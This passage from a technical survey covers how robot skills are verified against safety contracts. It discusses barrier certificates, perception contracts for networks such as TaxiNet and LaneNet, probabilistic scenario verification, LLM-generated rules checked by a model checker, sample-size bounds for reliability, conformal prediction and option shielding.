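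Bhave and Khound require the condition to hold for the worst possible value of any missing information. They prove that a certificate that passes this check is valid for every obstacle on every map. They also give a quick test of whether a set of coordinates might have lost information. A quadrotor has 12 state variables and a spherical obstacle has four (its centre and radius). Moving the whole scene in any of three directions or turning it about the vertical changes nothing, which leaves $12 + 4 - 4 = 12$ quantities that can matter. A set of nine coordinates failed the test, and the set didn't determine the rates of change of six of them. A set of 12, measured in the quadrotor's own frame, passed.

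The theorem is exact, but the researchers checked its conditions only on sampled states and boxes, and they describe the result as a statistical estimate. With several obstacles, the theorem also assumes that one command can satisfy all their constraints at once.

Transfer between different robots is less well established. *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues, 2026) takes a certificate for a simple model, a point that can accelerate in any direction, and applies it to a quadrotor. Each quadrotor state corresponds to a state of the point. The transferred certificate is the point's certificate minus a margin that grows with the mismatch between the two systems.

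The proof has a gap. It applies the inequality to every command, but the definition of a control barrier function guarantees only that at least one command satisfies it. If the inequality held for every command, no command would need correcting. The point can brake in any direction immediately, but a quadrotor must tilt first, so a safe command for the point may have no counterpart on the quadrotor. In the one simulated flight, the quadrotor avoided all obstacles, but the point copied the quadrotor's position and velocity, so the mismatch and the margin were zero and the flight did not test the margin.

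### Robots that turn

Sum-of-squares methods avoid the computation a grid requires by writing a polynomial as a sum of squared polynomials, which proves that it is never negative. But most robots rotate, so their equations contain sines and cosines, which are not polynomials. The usual remedy is to divide the range of angles into sectors and approximate the sines and cosines in each sector with polynomials, with a bound on the error.

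Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting*, remove the approximation. For a robot with heading $\theta$ and turning rate $\omega$, they introduce the variables $c = \cos\theta$ and $s = \sin\theta$, which obey

$$\dot c = -s\,\omega, \qquad \dot s = c\,\omega, \qquad c^2 + s^2 = 1.$$

The equations of motion are now exact polynomials, at the price of an extra variable or two and the constraint that ties them together.

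The researchers compared this exact version with a 16-sector approximation. For a vehicle with five state variables, the exact version certified 55.9% of sampled states in 5.9 minutes, while the approximation certified 51.1% in 32.8 minutes. For a planar drone with six state variables, the exact version certified 56.0% in 114 minutes, while the approximation certified 51.9% in 170 minutes. The researchers also cite an earlier test in which FOSSIL 2.0, a program that searches for neural certificates, did not finish on either system within 10,000 seconds.

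These proofs are for continuous time, and a simple conversion to time steps breaks them, because after one step $c^2 + s^2$ is slightly more than 1. Chaubey and colleagues therefore add a separate margin for the time between commands. Their program also computes its own polynomial controller along with the certificate, so it does not check an already trained neural skill. In principle, one could turn a network with smooth neurons into polynomials in the same way, with an extra variable for each neuron. But a degree-four certificate like theirs has up to 210 terms in six variables, and adding a hundred neurons would raise that to about 5.8 million.

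## Deciding from sensor data whether a contract's conditions hold

A skill contract's conditions are about the true state of the robot and its surroundings, but a planner has only camera images, laser scans and whatever its software infers from them. If the software misjudges whether a condition holds, the contract can fail even though the skill and its proof are sound.

If the camera's estimate of $x$, the distance from the centre line, can be off by 2 cm, each part of the contracts for "straight" and "turn", the skills from the earlier example, can fail in a different way.

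- **Precondition.** A turn may start within 0.08 m of the centre line. The robot is at 0.09 m, the camera reports 0.07 m, and the planner starts the turn. The contract promises nothing about what follows.
- **Invariant.** The robot must stay within 0.20 m on a straight. An unusually large wheel slip carries it to 0.21 m, the camera reports 0.19 m, and nobody learns of the breach.
- **Postcondition.** A turn must end within 0.10 m. The robot stops at 0.11 m, the camera reports 0.09 m, and the skill reports success. The straight that comes next then starts outside its own precondition.

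### What a margin costs

If the error never exceeds a known bound $\varepsilon$, the planner can restore soundness by shrinking the precondition by $\varepsilon$, as it did for the test between two turns. With an error of up to 0.02 m, the planner starts a turn only if the camera measures 0.06 m or less.

The margin makes the planner reject some starts that the contract permits. The contract allows a robot at 0.05 m to start a turn, but the planner rejects the start if the camera reports 0.07 m. Only robots within 0.04 m, half of the permitted range, are certain to pass. The loss grows with the number of state variables. If the margin removes a quarter of the range in each of six variables, only 18% of the permitted readings remain.

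The other parts need the same correction. "Turn" has to continue until the camera reading is 0.08 m or less, and an alarm for the invariant of "straight" has to go off at a reading of 0.18 m, which will sometimes happen when the robot is only 0.16 m out.

Margins work for distances and angles, but a predicate such as "gripper holds cup" has no boundary to move inwards, and its classifier is either right or wrong. For a neural network that reads camera images, nobody knows the error bound $\varepsilon$ in advance. Engineers can instead ask how large an error the skill can tolerate.

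### Perception contracts

A perception error also changes the robot's motion, because the policy acts on the estimate. The policy for "straight" commands a sideways speed of $-2$ times the position it receives. If it receives $x + e$ instead of $x$, the next position is $0.8x - 0.2e$. A constant error of 5 cm therefore pushes the robot 1 cm sideways per step, as far as the wheel slip that made this contract false. Without slip, the robot is certain to reach $Q$ only if the error stays below 5 cm.

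The invariant alone allows much larger position errors, and the limit depends on where the robot is. A robot on the centre line can misjudge its position by up to 1 m and still be within 0.2 m of the line after the next step. A robot 0.2 m from the line can underestimate its distance by only 0.2 m, but can overestimate it by up to 1.8 m because an overestimate makes it steer back harder.

Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, make this idea general. Let $p$ be the true value of whatever the network estimates, such as distance and heading, and let $\hat p$ be the estimate. A perception contract is a condition $C(p, \hat p)$ that allows only harmless errors. For an inductive invariant $J$ and every disturbance $w$ that the environment assumption allows,

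$$s \in J \ \text{ and } \ C(p(s), \hat p) \ \Rightarrow\ f(s, \pi(\hat p), w) \in J.$$

If the network meets this condition in every state the system can reach, the system stays in $J$. A solver can check this implication because it involves only the controller and a model of the vehicle. But engineers can only test whether the network meets the condition, because no formula describes all the images a real road can produce.

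The invariant must also tolerate small perception errors. For a car that follows a lane, Astorga and colleagues first required that $V$, a combined measure of distance and heading error, never increase. This is easy to satisfy with perfect perception, but when the car is almost on the centre line, a tiny error can put its estimated position on the wrong side. The car then steers slightly away from the line, and $V$ rises even though nothing dangerous has happened. They relaxed the requirement to $V(s') \le \max(V(s), \rho)$, which lets $V$ increase near the centre line as long as it does not exceed $\rho$.

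The Perceptor program learns the contract from images with known true positions. It uses the same kind of loop that trains certificates, in which a learner proposes a decision tree that accepts all the harmless estimates in the data, and a solver looks for an accepted estimate that would break the invariant. The images came from a simulated electric car whose lane-detection network, LaneNet, processed 24,144 of them. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and headings into 40 regions. Every training image led to harmless steering in 30 of the regions under the relaxed invariant and in 22 under the strict one. The more detailed version of Perceptor found a contract for all 40 regions with the car's speed anywhere between 2.5 and 3 m/s.

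People would struggle to write these contracts. One, for example, applies when a car is 0.6 to 1.2 m left of the centre line and turned slightly towards it. If the distance error in metres and the heading error in radians add up to less than 0.163, the heading error must be below 0.132. If they add up to more, a second rule applies.

On 800 new simulated drives, the contracts correctly separated harmless from harmful estimates 99.9% of the time in the 30 good regions, at constant speed. In the other ten regions, the network is known to break its contract. When the car is near the edge of the lane and facing outwards, the network's estimates are sometimes so wrong that the controller steers off the road. An engineer writing a skill contract for this car should choose $P$ and $I$ so that the car never enters that situation. The contracts' proofs also have a small gap, because Perceptor accepted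 a contract when the solver returned only false counterexamples caused by rounding.

### Requirements for a network nobody has examined

Perceptor needs images from the network in question. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues derive the requirement on the network from the rest of the system alone, much as the quotient gives the contract of a missing component. Their example is TaxiNet, a 24-layer network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to it from a camera image. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

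The researchers modelled the controller and the aircraft with three positions (left, centre, right) and three headings. A program combines this model with the two safety rules, finds every sequence of estimates after which the aircraft could break either rule, and forbids those sequences. The remaining sequences form the weakest assumption, which excludes no more than safety requires.

If the assumption mentions both true states and estimates, engineers can derive a separate rule for each true state. When the aircraft is centred and pointing straight ahead, all nine possible estimates are acceptable for the next step. When it is on the right and pointing straight ahead, six are acceptable. When it is on the right and pointing further right, only the three that make the controller turn left are acceptable, so the network can misjudge the state as long as the controller still turns left. As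 with the corridor robot, the tolerance for error shrinks towards the edge.

A second version of the assumption refers only to the estimates, so software can check it during a run without access to the true position. It is also smaller than the model of the controller and aircraft, with 7 states instead of 99. With 101 positions instead of three, the assumption has 301 states and the model has 92,709. The program computed this larger assumption in 82 seconds.

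Păsăreanu and colleagues then used error rates from 11,108 images to estimate how often TaxiNet would violate the second version. In their model, an aircraft that aborts at the first violation never breaks a safety rule. But the probability of a violation, and therefore of an abort, approaches 1 as the run gets longer. It rises more slowly for a more accurate network.

### Scenario-based verification

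An aircraft can survive many estimates that break such a requirement, so the probability of an accident is the more useful figure. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) calculates it separately for each set of conditions. TaxiNet estimates the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones.

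For each true state and each kind of lighting, the researchers counted how often the network gave each possible estimate. They combined these frequencies with a model of the controller and the aircraft, now with five positions, to get a Markov chain, a table of probabilities for moving from one state to the next. A scenario is a stretch of 20 steps in one kind of light. Its summary consists of a vector $b$, with the probability of an error from each start state, and a matrix $A$, with the probabilities of ending in each of the other states. Two scenarios in a row have the summary

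$$(A_1A_2,\ \ b_1 + A_1b_2),$$

because the aircraft can fail in the first scenario, or survive it and fail in the second. A linear program then finds the worst case over all permitted starts. The results below are for an aircraft that starts centred and pointing straight ahead with a probability of at least 90%.

| Lighting in the two scenarios | Highest probability of an error |
|---|---|
| bright, then bright | 3.0% |
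| bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| all images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for the dark. A contract for this system therefore needs "bright light" in its environment assumption $A$, and something has to check whether the light is bright.

Watson and colleagues also give a sequence rule for contracts with probabilities. They write $\{\varphi\}\,C\,\{\psi\}\,\{\varepsilon\}$ if scenario $C$, started under condition $\varphi$, fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$ and otherwise ends under condition $\psi$. Here $\varphi$ and $\psi$ restrict how likely each state is, as in "centred with a probability of at least 90%". If $\psi_1$ implies $\varphi_2$, the two scenarios in a row fail with probability at most $1 - (1-\varepsilon_1)(1-\varepsilon_2)$. If every scenario preserves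 the same $\varphi$ and fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$, then $k$ scenarios in any order fail with probability at most

$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k.$$

For bright light alone, the researchers proved this with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, which gives about 10% after ten scenarios. For any mixture of bright and dark, they used $\varepsilon = 0.306$, which gives 52% after two scenarios and 84% after five.

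They applied the same method to an F1Tenth racing car on a coarse grid, with headings in steps of 45 degrees. A network with two layers of 128 neurons estimates the car's state from 21 laser rays. From a good start, the car's probability of failure is at most 6.9% over four right turns, at most 33.8% over four left turns, and zero on straights. For tracks with segments in any order, the bound per segment is 74%, which is too high to be useful, but it drops to 13% without left turns.

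Computing all the summaries for the car took six minutes on a laptop, far less time than the 2021 reachability proof for a similar car took. But the grid model is much cruder and assumes that the segment type is always identified correctly, while the earlier proof allowed for mode-prediction errors. Watson and colleagues advise taking the probabilities "with a grain of salt". One reason for caution is that the Markov chain draws a new error at every step. Consecutive camera images are nearly identical, so a real network may repeat a mistake for several steps, and repeated errors in one direction carry an aircraft further than errors that partly cancel out.

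### PACTS

TaxiNet estimates a position, and a program can use that estimate to compute whether a condition holds. For skills that handle objects, planners need predicates such as "barrier open" or "block aligned", and engineers usually train a classifier for these separately from the policy. The classifier and the policy can disagree. For example, if a robot can push a block in two ways that lead to different results, the policy may choose one while the classifier predicts the result of the other.

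Quartey, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition*, train one network to generate both actions and predicate values. Given the current observation, their Predicate-Action Skills (PACTS) generate the next several actions and, for each of those steps, a value between 0 and 1 for each predicate. In one version, the network learns to remove random noise added to recorded actions and their predicate labels. At run time, it starts from pure noise and refines actions and predicates together, so that they describe the same course of events.

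A person supplies the list of predicates and each skill's preconditions and effects, which correspond to $P$ and $Q$. The method has no counterpart of $I$, although the predicted values for future steps could in principle warn of a breach. During a run, the system repeats four steps:

1. The network generates actions and predicate values from the latest observation.
2. The robot executes the first action or the first few.
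3. The software rounds the predicted values for the next step to yes or no and treats them as the current state.
4. If this state contains the skill's intended effects, the skill ends and the planner chooses the next one.

The values in step 3 are predictions. Quartey and colleagues point out that the network produces them before it receives the next observation, which influences only the following prediction. If the network predicts "cup on table" just as the cup slips, the skill ends as a success and the planner chooses the next skill as if the cup were on the table. New images can correct the mistake only after that next skill has started, possibly with its precondition false.

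The May 2026 paper describes each value as the model's confidence in a predicate. Quartey's doctoral dissertation, *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (October 2026), calls it a "soft prediction" and adds that falling between 0 and 1 does not make it a calibrated probability. Predicates given a value of 0.9 may not hold nine times in ten, so raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would not provide a known safety margin. Whether the predictions match what happens is "an empirical question", according to the dissertation.

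The main test was PushBarrier, a two-dimensional simulation in which a robot presses a button to open a barrier and then pushes two blocks to their targets. PACTS had a higher average reward and more accurate predicates than both separate models and a network that shares its image processing but has separate outputs. This held for all four combinations of training method and network type, with seven runs for each policy. The best version of PACTS reached the maximum reward of 1.00 with 93.8% predicate accuracy, compared with 0.83 and 79.4% for separate models.

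This advantage mostly disappeared on two simulated three-dimensional tasks, one in a kitchen and one preparing coffee. PACTS earned less reward than a policy without predicates in three of the four combinations, and its predicates were more accurate than a separate classifier's in two of the four. However, when the simulated robot carried out PACTS's generated actions, the predicted predicates agreed almost perfectly with the true ones over the whole prediction horizon.

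For planning, the researchers trained a separate model for each skill and showed that an ordinary planner could combine them in new ways. In one PushBarrier run, the goal was to align only one block, and the barrier closed while the robot was pushing the block. The predicates detected the change, and the planner had the robot reopen the barrier and finish. A real robot arm also packed chosen subsets of four coloured cubes, although the demonstrations had always packed all four. The dissertation describes this test as qualitative, and neither work reports a success rate for it.

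### VASO

In PACTS, people write the conditions. *VASO* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) instead uses language models to write them and a model checker, a program that searches all runs of a finite model for violations, to help correct them. Each skill has four parts. The user supplies global rules that must always hold, such as "if the robot sees a person, it stops at the next step", and these act as the invariant. The language model writes a local rule for the skill's purpose, a template for plans, and a labelling function, which is a short program that translates sensor outputs and commands into the predicates used in the rules.

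The model checker, NuSMV, first tests whether the local rule is compatible with the global ones. In one case, the local rule sent the robot forward when a global rule required it to stop, and the language model had to rewrite the local rule. A second language model then writes a plan from the template. VASO uses the labelling function to convert the plan into an automaton, and NuSMV looks for a run that breaks a rule. If it finds one, VASO describes the violation in words and the first language model revises the skill, while both models' weights stay fixed.

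One template had a quadcopter climb at 1 m/s for ten seconds, although its altitude had to stay below 10 m. The violation is easy to overlook because the drone only just reaches the limit. After one round of feedback, the language model halved the climb speed.

Yang and colleagues tested VASO with 11 rules and 400 plans for the quadcopter and a wheeled robot. Their main result is 97.2% compliance after fewer than 100 training samples, compared with 93.5% for the best method that retrains the language model. (Elsewhere the paper gives 96.6%.) Compliance is the average share of rules that a plan satisfies, so the share of plans that satisfy every rule may be lower. For example, if every faulty plan broke one rule in five, 97.2% compliance would mean that about one plan in seven was faulty.

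A plan that fails the check need never run, so these failures cost time rather than safety. The greater danger is a plan that passes when it should fail, which can happen because a language model also writes the labelling function and nobody verifies it. Yang and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only if this function is correct, and they give an example in which it is not. The quadcopter may fly at no more than 1 m/s, but the labelling function leaves out vertical speed. For a command of 0.8 m/s north, 0.6 m/s east and 0.5 m/s upwards, it calculates

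$$\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.6^2} = 1.0 \quad \text{instead of} \quad \sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.6^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 1.12.$$

NuSMV therefore approves a plan that breaks the speed limit. Replacing the generated labelling functions with handwritten ones changed the final compliance score by less than 1%, so such mistakes seem to be rare. But a mistake in a labelling function affects every plan that VASO checks with it, and an average over many skills can hide one skill that is always wrong.

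Even a labelling function without mistakes may produce labels that don't match the world. In the published code for the wheeled robot, "speed" is the last speed the software commanded, and "person observed" is the output of an object detector. NuSMV can then prove that the robot stops whenever the detector reports a person. The robot would still satisfy this rule if it drove into someone the detector missed. Ruling out such a collision would require a perception contract for the detector.

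## Estimating a contract's reliability from sampled runs

Engineers can rarely prove that a skill satisfies its contract if it reads camera images or moves a dozen joints, but they can run the skill many times and count the violations. The count supports a weaker contract that holds with at least a stated probability. The number of runs limits how high that probability can be. Its meaning for a plan also depends on where the runs started.

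### Contracts that hold with a probability

A skill satisfies the probabilistic contract $(P, I, Q)$ with time bound $T$ and reliability $p$ if

$$\forall s_0 \in P:\quad \Pr\big[\,\exists\, \tau \le T:\ s_\tau \in Q \ \text{ and } \ s_t \in I \ \text{ for all } 0 \le t \le \tau\,\big] \ \ge\ p.$$

The probability is over the disturbances and any random choices by the policy, so the environment assumption $A$ must also specify how likely each disturbance is. Engineers can prove such a contract with a reach-avoid supermartingale if they know the robot's dynamics and the noise distribution.

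If every handover is sound, a plan of $n$ skills succeeds with probability at least $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n$. The proof uses the same induction as the sequence rule, with one more factor for each skill. As with the CLAPS bounds, the failures don't have to be independent, because each $p$ holds from every start in $P$. But if a wet floor makes every skill less reliable, either the state must include the wetness or each $p$ must hold on wet floors too.

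Test runs from random start states estimate the average success rate over those states, and averages cannot be multiplied in this way. For example, the skill "straight" may start within 0.1 m of the centre line. If it always succeeds from within 0.098 m and always fails from further out, runs from evenly spread starts succeed 98% of the time. But if the turn before it always ends at 0.099 m, the plan always fails. The probabilistic contract covers this case correctly because it uses the worst start, which gives "straight" a reliability of $p = 0$.

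Multiplying the skills' average success rates gives the plan's success probability if the engineer samples each skill's starting states from the distribution the plan produces after the earlier skills have succeeded. The estimate is valid only for that plan, since another plan may start the skill elsewhere in $P$.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a skill violates its contract in a fraction $q$ of runs. The probability that $n$ independent runs contain no violation is $(1-q)^n$. This equals 5% when

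$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the true violation rate were higher than $3/n$, the chance of seeing $n$ clean runs would be less than 5%. So $3/n$ is a 95% upper bound on the violation rate, for starts drawn the same way as in the test. After 1,000 clean runs the bound is 0.3%, so a plan of 50 such skills could fail with probability as high as $1 - 0.997^{50}$, or about 14%. To show that the plan's failure rate is below 0.1%, each skill's bound has to be below 0.002%, which takes about 150,000 clean runs per skill. The corridor skill takes 16 seconds, so testing it alone on a real robot would take four weeks of nonstop driving.

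These bounds also have to be correct simultaneously. Each has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so with 50 skills tested separately, the chance that every bound is correct could be as small as $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. The standard correction divides the permitted 5% among the skills, so each bound may have at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The rule then becomes $\ln(1000)/n$, or about $7/n$.

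| Clean runs per skill | Bound for a 50-skill plan, uncorrected | Bound for a 50-skill plan, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| 150,000 | 0.10% | 0.23% |
| 345,000 | 0.04% | 0.10% |

In general, a plan that makes $L$ skill calls, drawn from a library of $m$ different skills, stays below a failure probability $\varepsilon$ with 95% confidence if each skill has about

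$$n = \frac{L}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{m}{0.05}$$

clean runs. The length of the plan matters much more than the size of the library. If the 50-call plan only alternates between "straight" and "turn", each of the two still needs about 184,000 clean runs.

A skill also has to be much better than its target to have a good chance of passing such a test. One that fails on average twice in 100,000 runs has only a 5% chance of completing 150,000 runs without a violation. For a 90% chance, it can fail no more than about once in 1.4 million runs. If one violation occurs, the data still give a 95% bound, but the bound rises from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$.

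Testing the whole plan takes far fewer skill runs than testing each skill separately. About 3,000 runs of the complete plan without a failure bound its failure rate at 0.1%. These contain 150,000 skill runs, compared with 7.5 million for testing 50 skills separately, and they start each skill from the right entry distribution. But the result covers only that plan, and a skill library is meant to make plans that nobody has tested.

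### Letting the runs determine the invariant

So far the engineer has chosen $I$ and counted how often runs leave it. With conformal prediction, the engineer instead chooses an acceptable violation rate and computes $I$ from the runs. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys the method's uses in robotics.

For "straight", the engineer could record the largest distance from the centre line in each of $K$ runs and sort these distances. For a permitted violation rate $\delta$, the limit is the distance at position

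$$\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil,$$

counting from the smallest. With 999 runs and $\delta = 5\%$, this is the 950th. If a new run comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it stays within the limit with probability at least 95%. For $\delta = 0.1\%$ the limit is the largest of the 999 distances. With fewer runs the method gives no finite limit at that rate.

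The 0.1% rate from 999 runs is lower than the 0.3% that 1,000 clean runs supported because it is an average over all the sets of 999 runs that the engineer might have recorded. Some sets contain no bad run and give a limit that is too narrow. As Lindemann and colleagues explain, the true rate for a given set follows a beta distribution if the distances vary continuously. In this example, the true rate is above 0.3% for 5% of the sets, which agrees with the $3/n$ rule. An engineer who calibrates a skill once and then uses it for years should put 0.3% in the contract.

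Conformal prediction needs no model of the robot or the network. But its guarantee is also an average over start states, and according to the survey, a guarantee for each input is impossible without further assumptions. For example, engineers could assume that there are finitely many inputs and test each one, or assume a known Lipschitz constant and use a grid check like the one for certificates. A robust version allows for a bounded difference between the test distribution and the real one by taking a larger distance from the sorted list. If the difference is too large, the limit becomes infinite.

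Scenario optimisation extends the idea to several limits at once. The engineer collects runs, finds the best design that fits all of them, and gets a bound on how often future runs will break it. For a robot with six state variables, the design could be the smallest box that contains every recorded state. The box has 12 faces, and normally a single run determines each face. A new run leaves the box only if it would have set one of these 12 extremes. Each of the $n+1$ runs is equally likely to set a given extreme, so the probability of leaving the box is at most $12/(n+1)$. With 999 runs, the average violation rate is therefore at most 1.2%, compared with 0.1% for a single limit. A more detailed invariant can be narrower, but it needs more runs for the same reliability.

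### Planning with estimated reliabilities

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) uses each skill's reliability to choose the plan and to decide which skills to train. Each skill has an entry condition, an exit condition and a time horizon, which correspond to $P$, $Q$ and $T$. The skills have no separate invariant, but in the paper's main example, a labyrinth with lava in some rooms, touching the lava ends the run as a failure, so a skill succeeds only if it reaches its exit without touching lava.

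The skills must be composable: each skill's exit set must lie either entirely inside or entirely outside every skill's entry set. This is stricter than the handover condition, which applies only to skills that the plan runs in sequence. The library of "straight" and "turn" would fail because of the 2 cm mismatch between two turns, even if no plan took two turns in a row. In return, the planner can always determine which skills are available after a skill succeeds, without measuring the exact state.

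This allows a very small high-level model. It groups all states from which the same skills can start and treats each group as one state. Running skill $c$ leads to the next group with probability $p_c$ and to a failure state with probability $1 - p_c$, whichever entry state it starts from. The main theorem is that if every skill $c$ succeeds with probability at least $p_c$ from each of its entry states, the robot completes the task with at least the probability the model predicts.

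The proof bounds the probability of each route through the model separately. A route's probability in the model is the product of its $p_c$ values and the probabilities that the planner picks its skills. By the same induction as for a fixed plan, the real runs that follow the route have at least this probability. No run follows two routes, so adding the bounds for all successful routes gives a lower bound on the real probability of success.

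The theorem also lets a program calculate how reliable each skill must be for the task to meet a target such as 95% success. The program searches for the smallest total of required success rates $p_c$ that lets some plan meet the target. It then trains the skill that is furthest below its requirement, estimates that skill's new success rate and repeats the search. Once a skill has used up its training budget, its requirement can't exceed its latest estimated success rate.

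The grid version of the labyrinth has 1,600 states and 12 skills, and each command has a 10% chance of producing a different command's effect. The program first chose the shortest route, which uses four skills and passes through the lava rooms. The skill for the upper lava room needed a success rate of 97% but had reached 88% when its budget of 500,000 steps ran out. The program then switched to a longer route that avoids the lava. This route required a 99% success rate from each of its five skills, which gives $0.99^5$, or 95.1%, for the whole route.

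Training took fewer than two million steps, while a single network for the whole task needed about 30 million. Neary and colleagues call this comparison unfair because their method is given the entry and exit conditions and the single network is not. When the robot received only images of its surroundings, the skill for the lava room reached 94%, the model predicted 91% for the whole task, and the program again changed route. Another experiment used four labyrinths built from the same six rooms. By the fourth, the program could assemble a plan from skills it had already trained, and it predicted that the plan would meet the target before the robot had entered that labyrinth.

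The theorem requires the success rate from the worst entry state. The experiments instead use the average over 300 runs from random entry states, which the researchers describe as "only rough estimates" of the lower bound. In the grid labyrinth, the model's predictions closely matched the measured success rates, so the estimates were good enough for choosing a route, but they do not prove that the plan succeeds 95% of the time. Even if all 300 runs succeed for each of the five skills, the corrected lower bound on the plan's success rate is 92.6%. Raising it to 95% would take about 450 runs per skill, all successful, and the bound would still be based on averages over entry states instead of the worst one.

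The first version of this work, *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021), suggests computing a confidence interval with Hoeffding's inequality. With 95% confidence, the true success rate is then at most $\sqrt{\ln 20 / (2n)}$ below the measured one. For 300 runs this margin is 7 percentage points, so 300 runs without a failure would give a lower bound of only 93%, whereas the exact calculation gives 99%. Hoeffding's inequality is a poor choice for reliable skills because its margin doesn't shrink when failures are rare and the number of successes varies little.

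The program also tests a skill after every round of training and stops as soon as the estimates are high enough. A lucky sample can therefore end training, which biases the final estimates upward. Estimating again from a fresh set of runs after training would remove this bias.

### Safety critics

One number per skill hides the differences between start states. A safety critic is a learned function that predicts, for a given start state, the probability that a skill will run to its end without a violation. (Some earlier work used "safe" in another sense. Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2018), in *Safe Option-Critic*, favoured options whose rewards are predictable, which need not be free of violations.)

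*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia et al., 2026) introduces POS, a method that trains a safety critic for options. POS extends an existing kind of shield, a program that steers a policy away from unsafe commands. The existing shield uses a small set of logical rules to calculate the probability $g(s,a)$ that command $a$ is safe in state $s$, but it considers only the next step. If each step of the corridor skill is 99.9% safe, the shield does not intervene, yet the probability of completing 160 steps safely is only 85%.

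POS therefore defines the safety of an option $o$ as the expected product of $g$ over all its steps. This quantity, $G_o$, satisfies a recursive equation:

$$G_o(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a,\,s'}\Big[\, g(s,a)\,\big(\beta_o(s') + (1-\beta_o(s'))\,G_o(s')\big)\Big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\beta_o$ is the option's termination condition. The option is safe if its first command is safe and it then either stops or stays safe for the rest of the run. If options always end within $N$ steps, the equation has exactly one solution. A program can find it by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side at most $N$ times, since no run is long enough for the guess to affect the result after that.

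The expectation depends on how the world moves, which the robot does not know. The critic $\hat G_o$ therefore learns from observed steps. After each step from $s$ to $s'$, the program computes

$$y = g(s,a)\,\big(\beta_o(s') + (1-\beta_o(s'))\,\hat G_o(s')\big)$$

and moves $\hat G_o(s)$ a fraction of the way towards $y$. The correct values do not depend on how the planner chooses among options, so recorded steps from any planner can serve as training data. The program can train the critic in advance or while the planner learns.

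The planner then multiplies its probability of choosing each option by the critic's estimate and rescales the results to add up to 1. This makes unsafe options less likely without excluding them. If the planner gives probability 0.9 to an option that is 50% safe and 0.1 to one that is completely safe, the new probabilities are 0.82 and 0.18. If every option is 1% safe, the probabilities don't change. A planner that has to respect a contract would also need a safety threshold below which an option is unavailable.

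### Two maps

Ascari and colleagues tested POS in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. The agent has four options, one for driving to the next intersection in each direction. In half the episodes it is school time, and pedestrians stand on the shortest route. The Large Map also has a military zone that the agent must never enter, and the safe route is a long detour. On the smaller Stochastic Map, the agent has a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous move, so it may be unable to stop if it brakes close to a pedestrian.

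The violation counts cover 500,000 training steps and are averages over ten repetitions. The percentages show how many fewer violations POS had than each alternative.

| Map and alternative | POS, critic trained in advance | POS, critic trained along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Large Map, same options without protection | near-zero violations | 87% fewer |
| Large Map, options with a limit on violations | near-zero violations | 83% fewer |
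| Stochastic Map, options with a limit on violations | 99% fewer | 80% fewer |
| Stochastic Map, options with a penalty per violation | 99% fewer | 79% fewer |
| Stochastic Map, one-step shield | 98% fewer | 75% fewer |

The one-step shield is the most relevant comparison for contracts because it uses the same rules but doesn't look ahead to the end of the option. On the Large Map, it had few violations but never learned to reach the goal. POS learned to reach the goal on both maps.

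An 83% reduction still leaves many violations. In the tuning runs for the Large Map, the method with a limit on violations averaged about 770 violations, so an 83% cut would leave roughly 130. Training the critic in advance avoids nearly all of these, but it requires a separate data-collection phase, in which the robot runs options before the critic can evaluate them. For a physical robot, this phase should take place in a simulator.

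The results depend on several assumptions. The researchers wrote the four options by hand, assumed the safety rules were correct and gave the agent noise-free sensors. The product of the $g$ values also treats the safety of each step as independent of the others once the run is known. This makes no difference with perfect sensors, because every $g$ is 0 or 1, but it can matter a lot with imperfect ones. Suppose a detector gives a 10% probability that a person is standing in the lane, and the robot drives through that stretch in ten steps. The product is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, but the true probability of safety is 90% because there is either one person in the lane or none.

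In contract terms, the critic estimates how reliably the option maintains $I$, not whether it reaches $Q$, so an option that never moves would get a perfect score. The estimate also has no confidence bound. An engineer could add one by testing the critic on new runs, for example by checking how often options it rates above 99% violate a rule. The $3/n$ rule would then apply to that group of starts as a whole.

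### ScenicProver

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines three kinds of evidence that a system's components satisfy their contracts: proofs that the Lean proof checker accepts, simulated tests, and assumptions that the user enters, such as a manufacturer's specification. Each piece of evidence provides a lower bound $p$ on the probability that a contract holds and a confidence $c$ that the bound is correct. For a proof, both are 1.

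If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least $p_1$ and $p_2$, both hold together with probability at least

$$p_1 + p_2 - 1,$$

with confidence $c_1 c_2$ if the two pieces of evidence are independent. This rule adds failure rates instead of multiplying success rates. It is slightly weaker (50 skills at 0.3% give 15% instead of 14%), but it does not need a bound for every start state. Averages are enough, as long as both refer to the same distribution of runs of the whole system.

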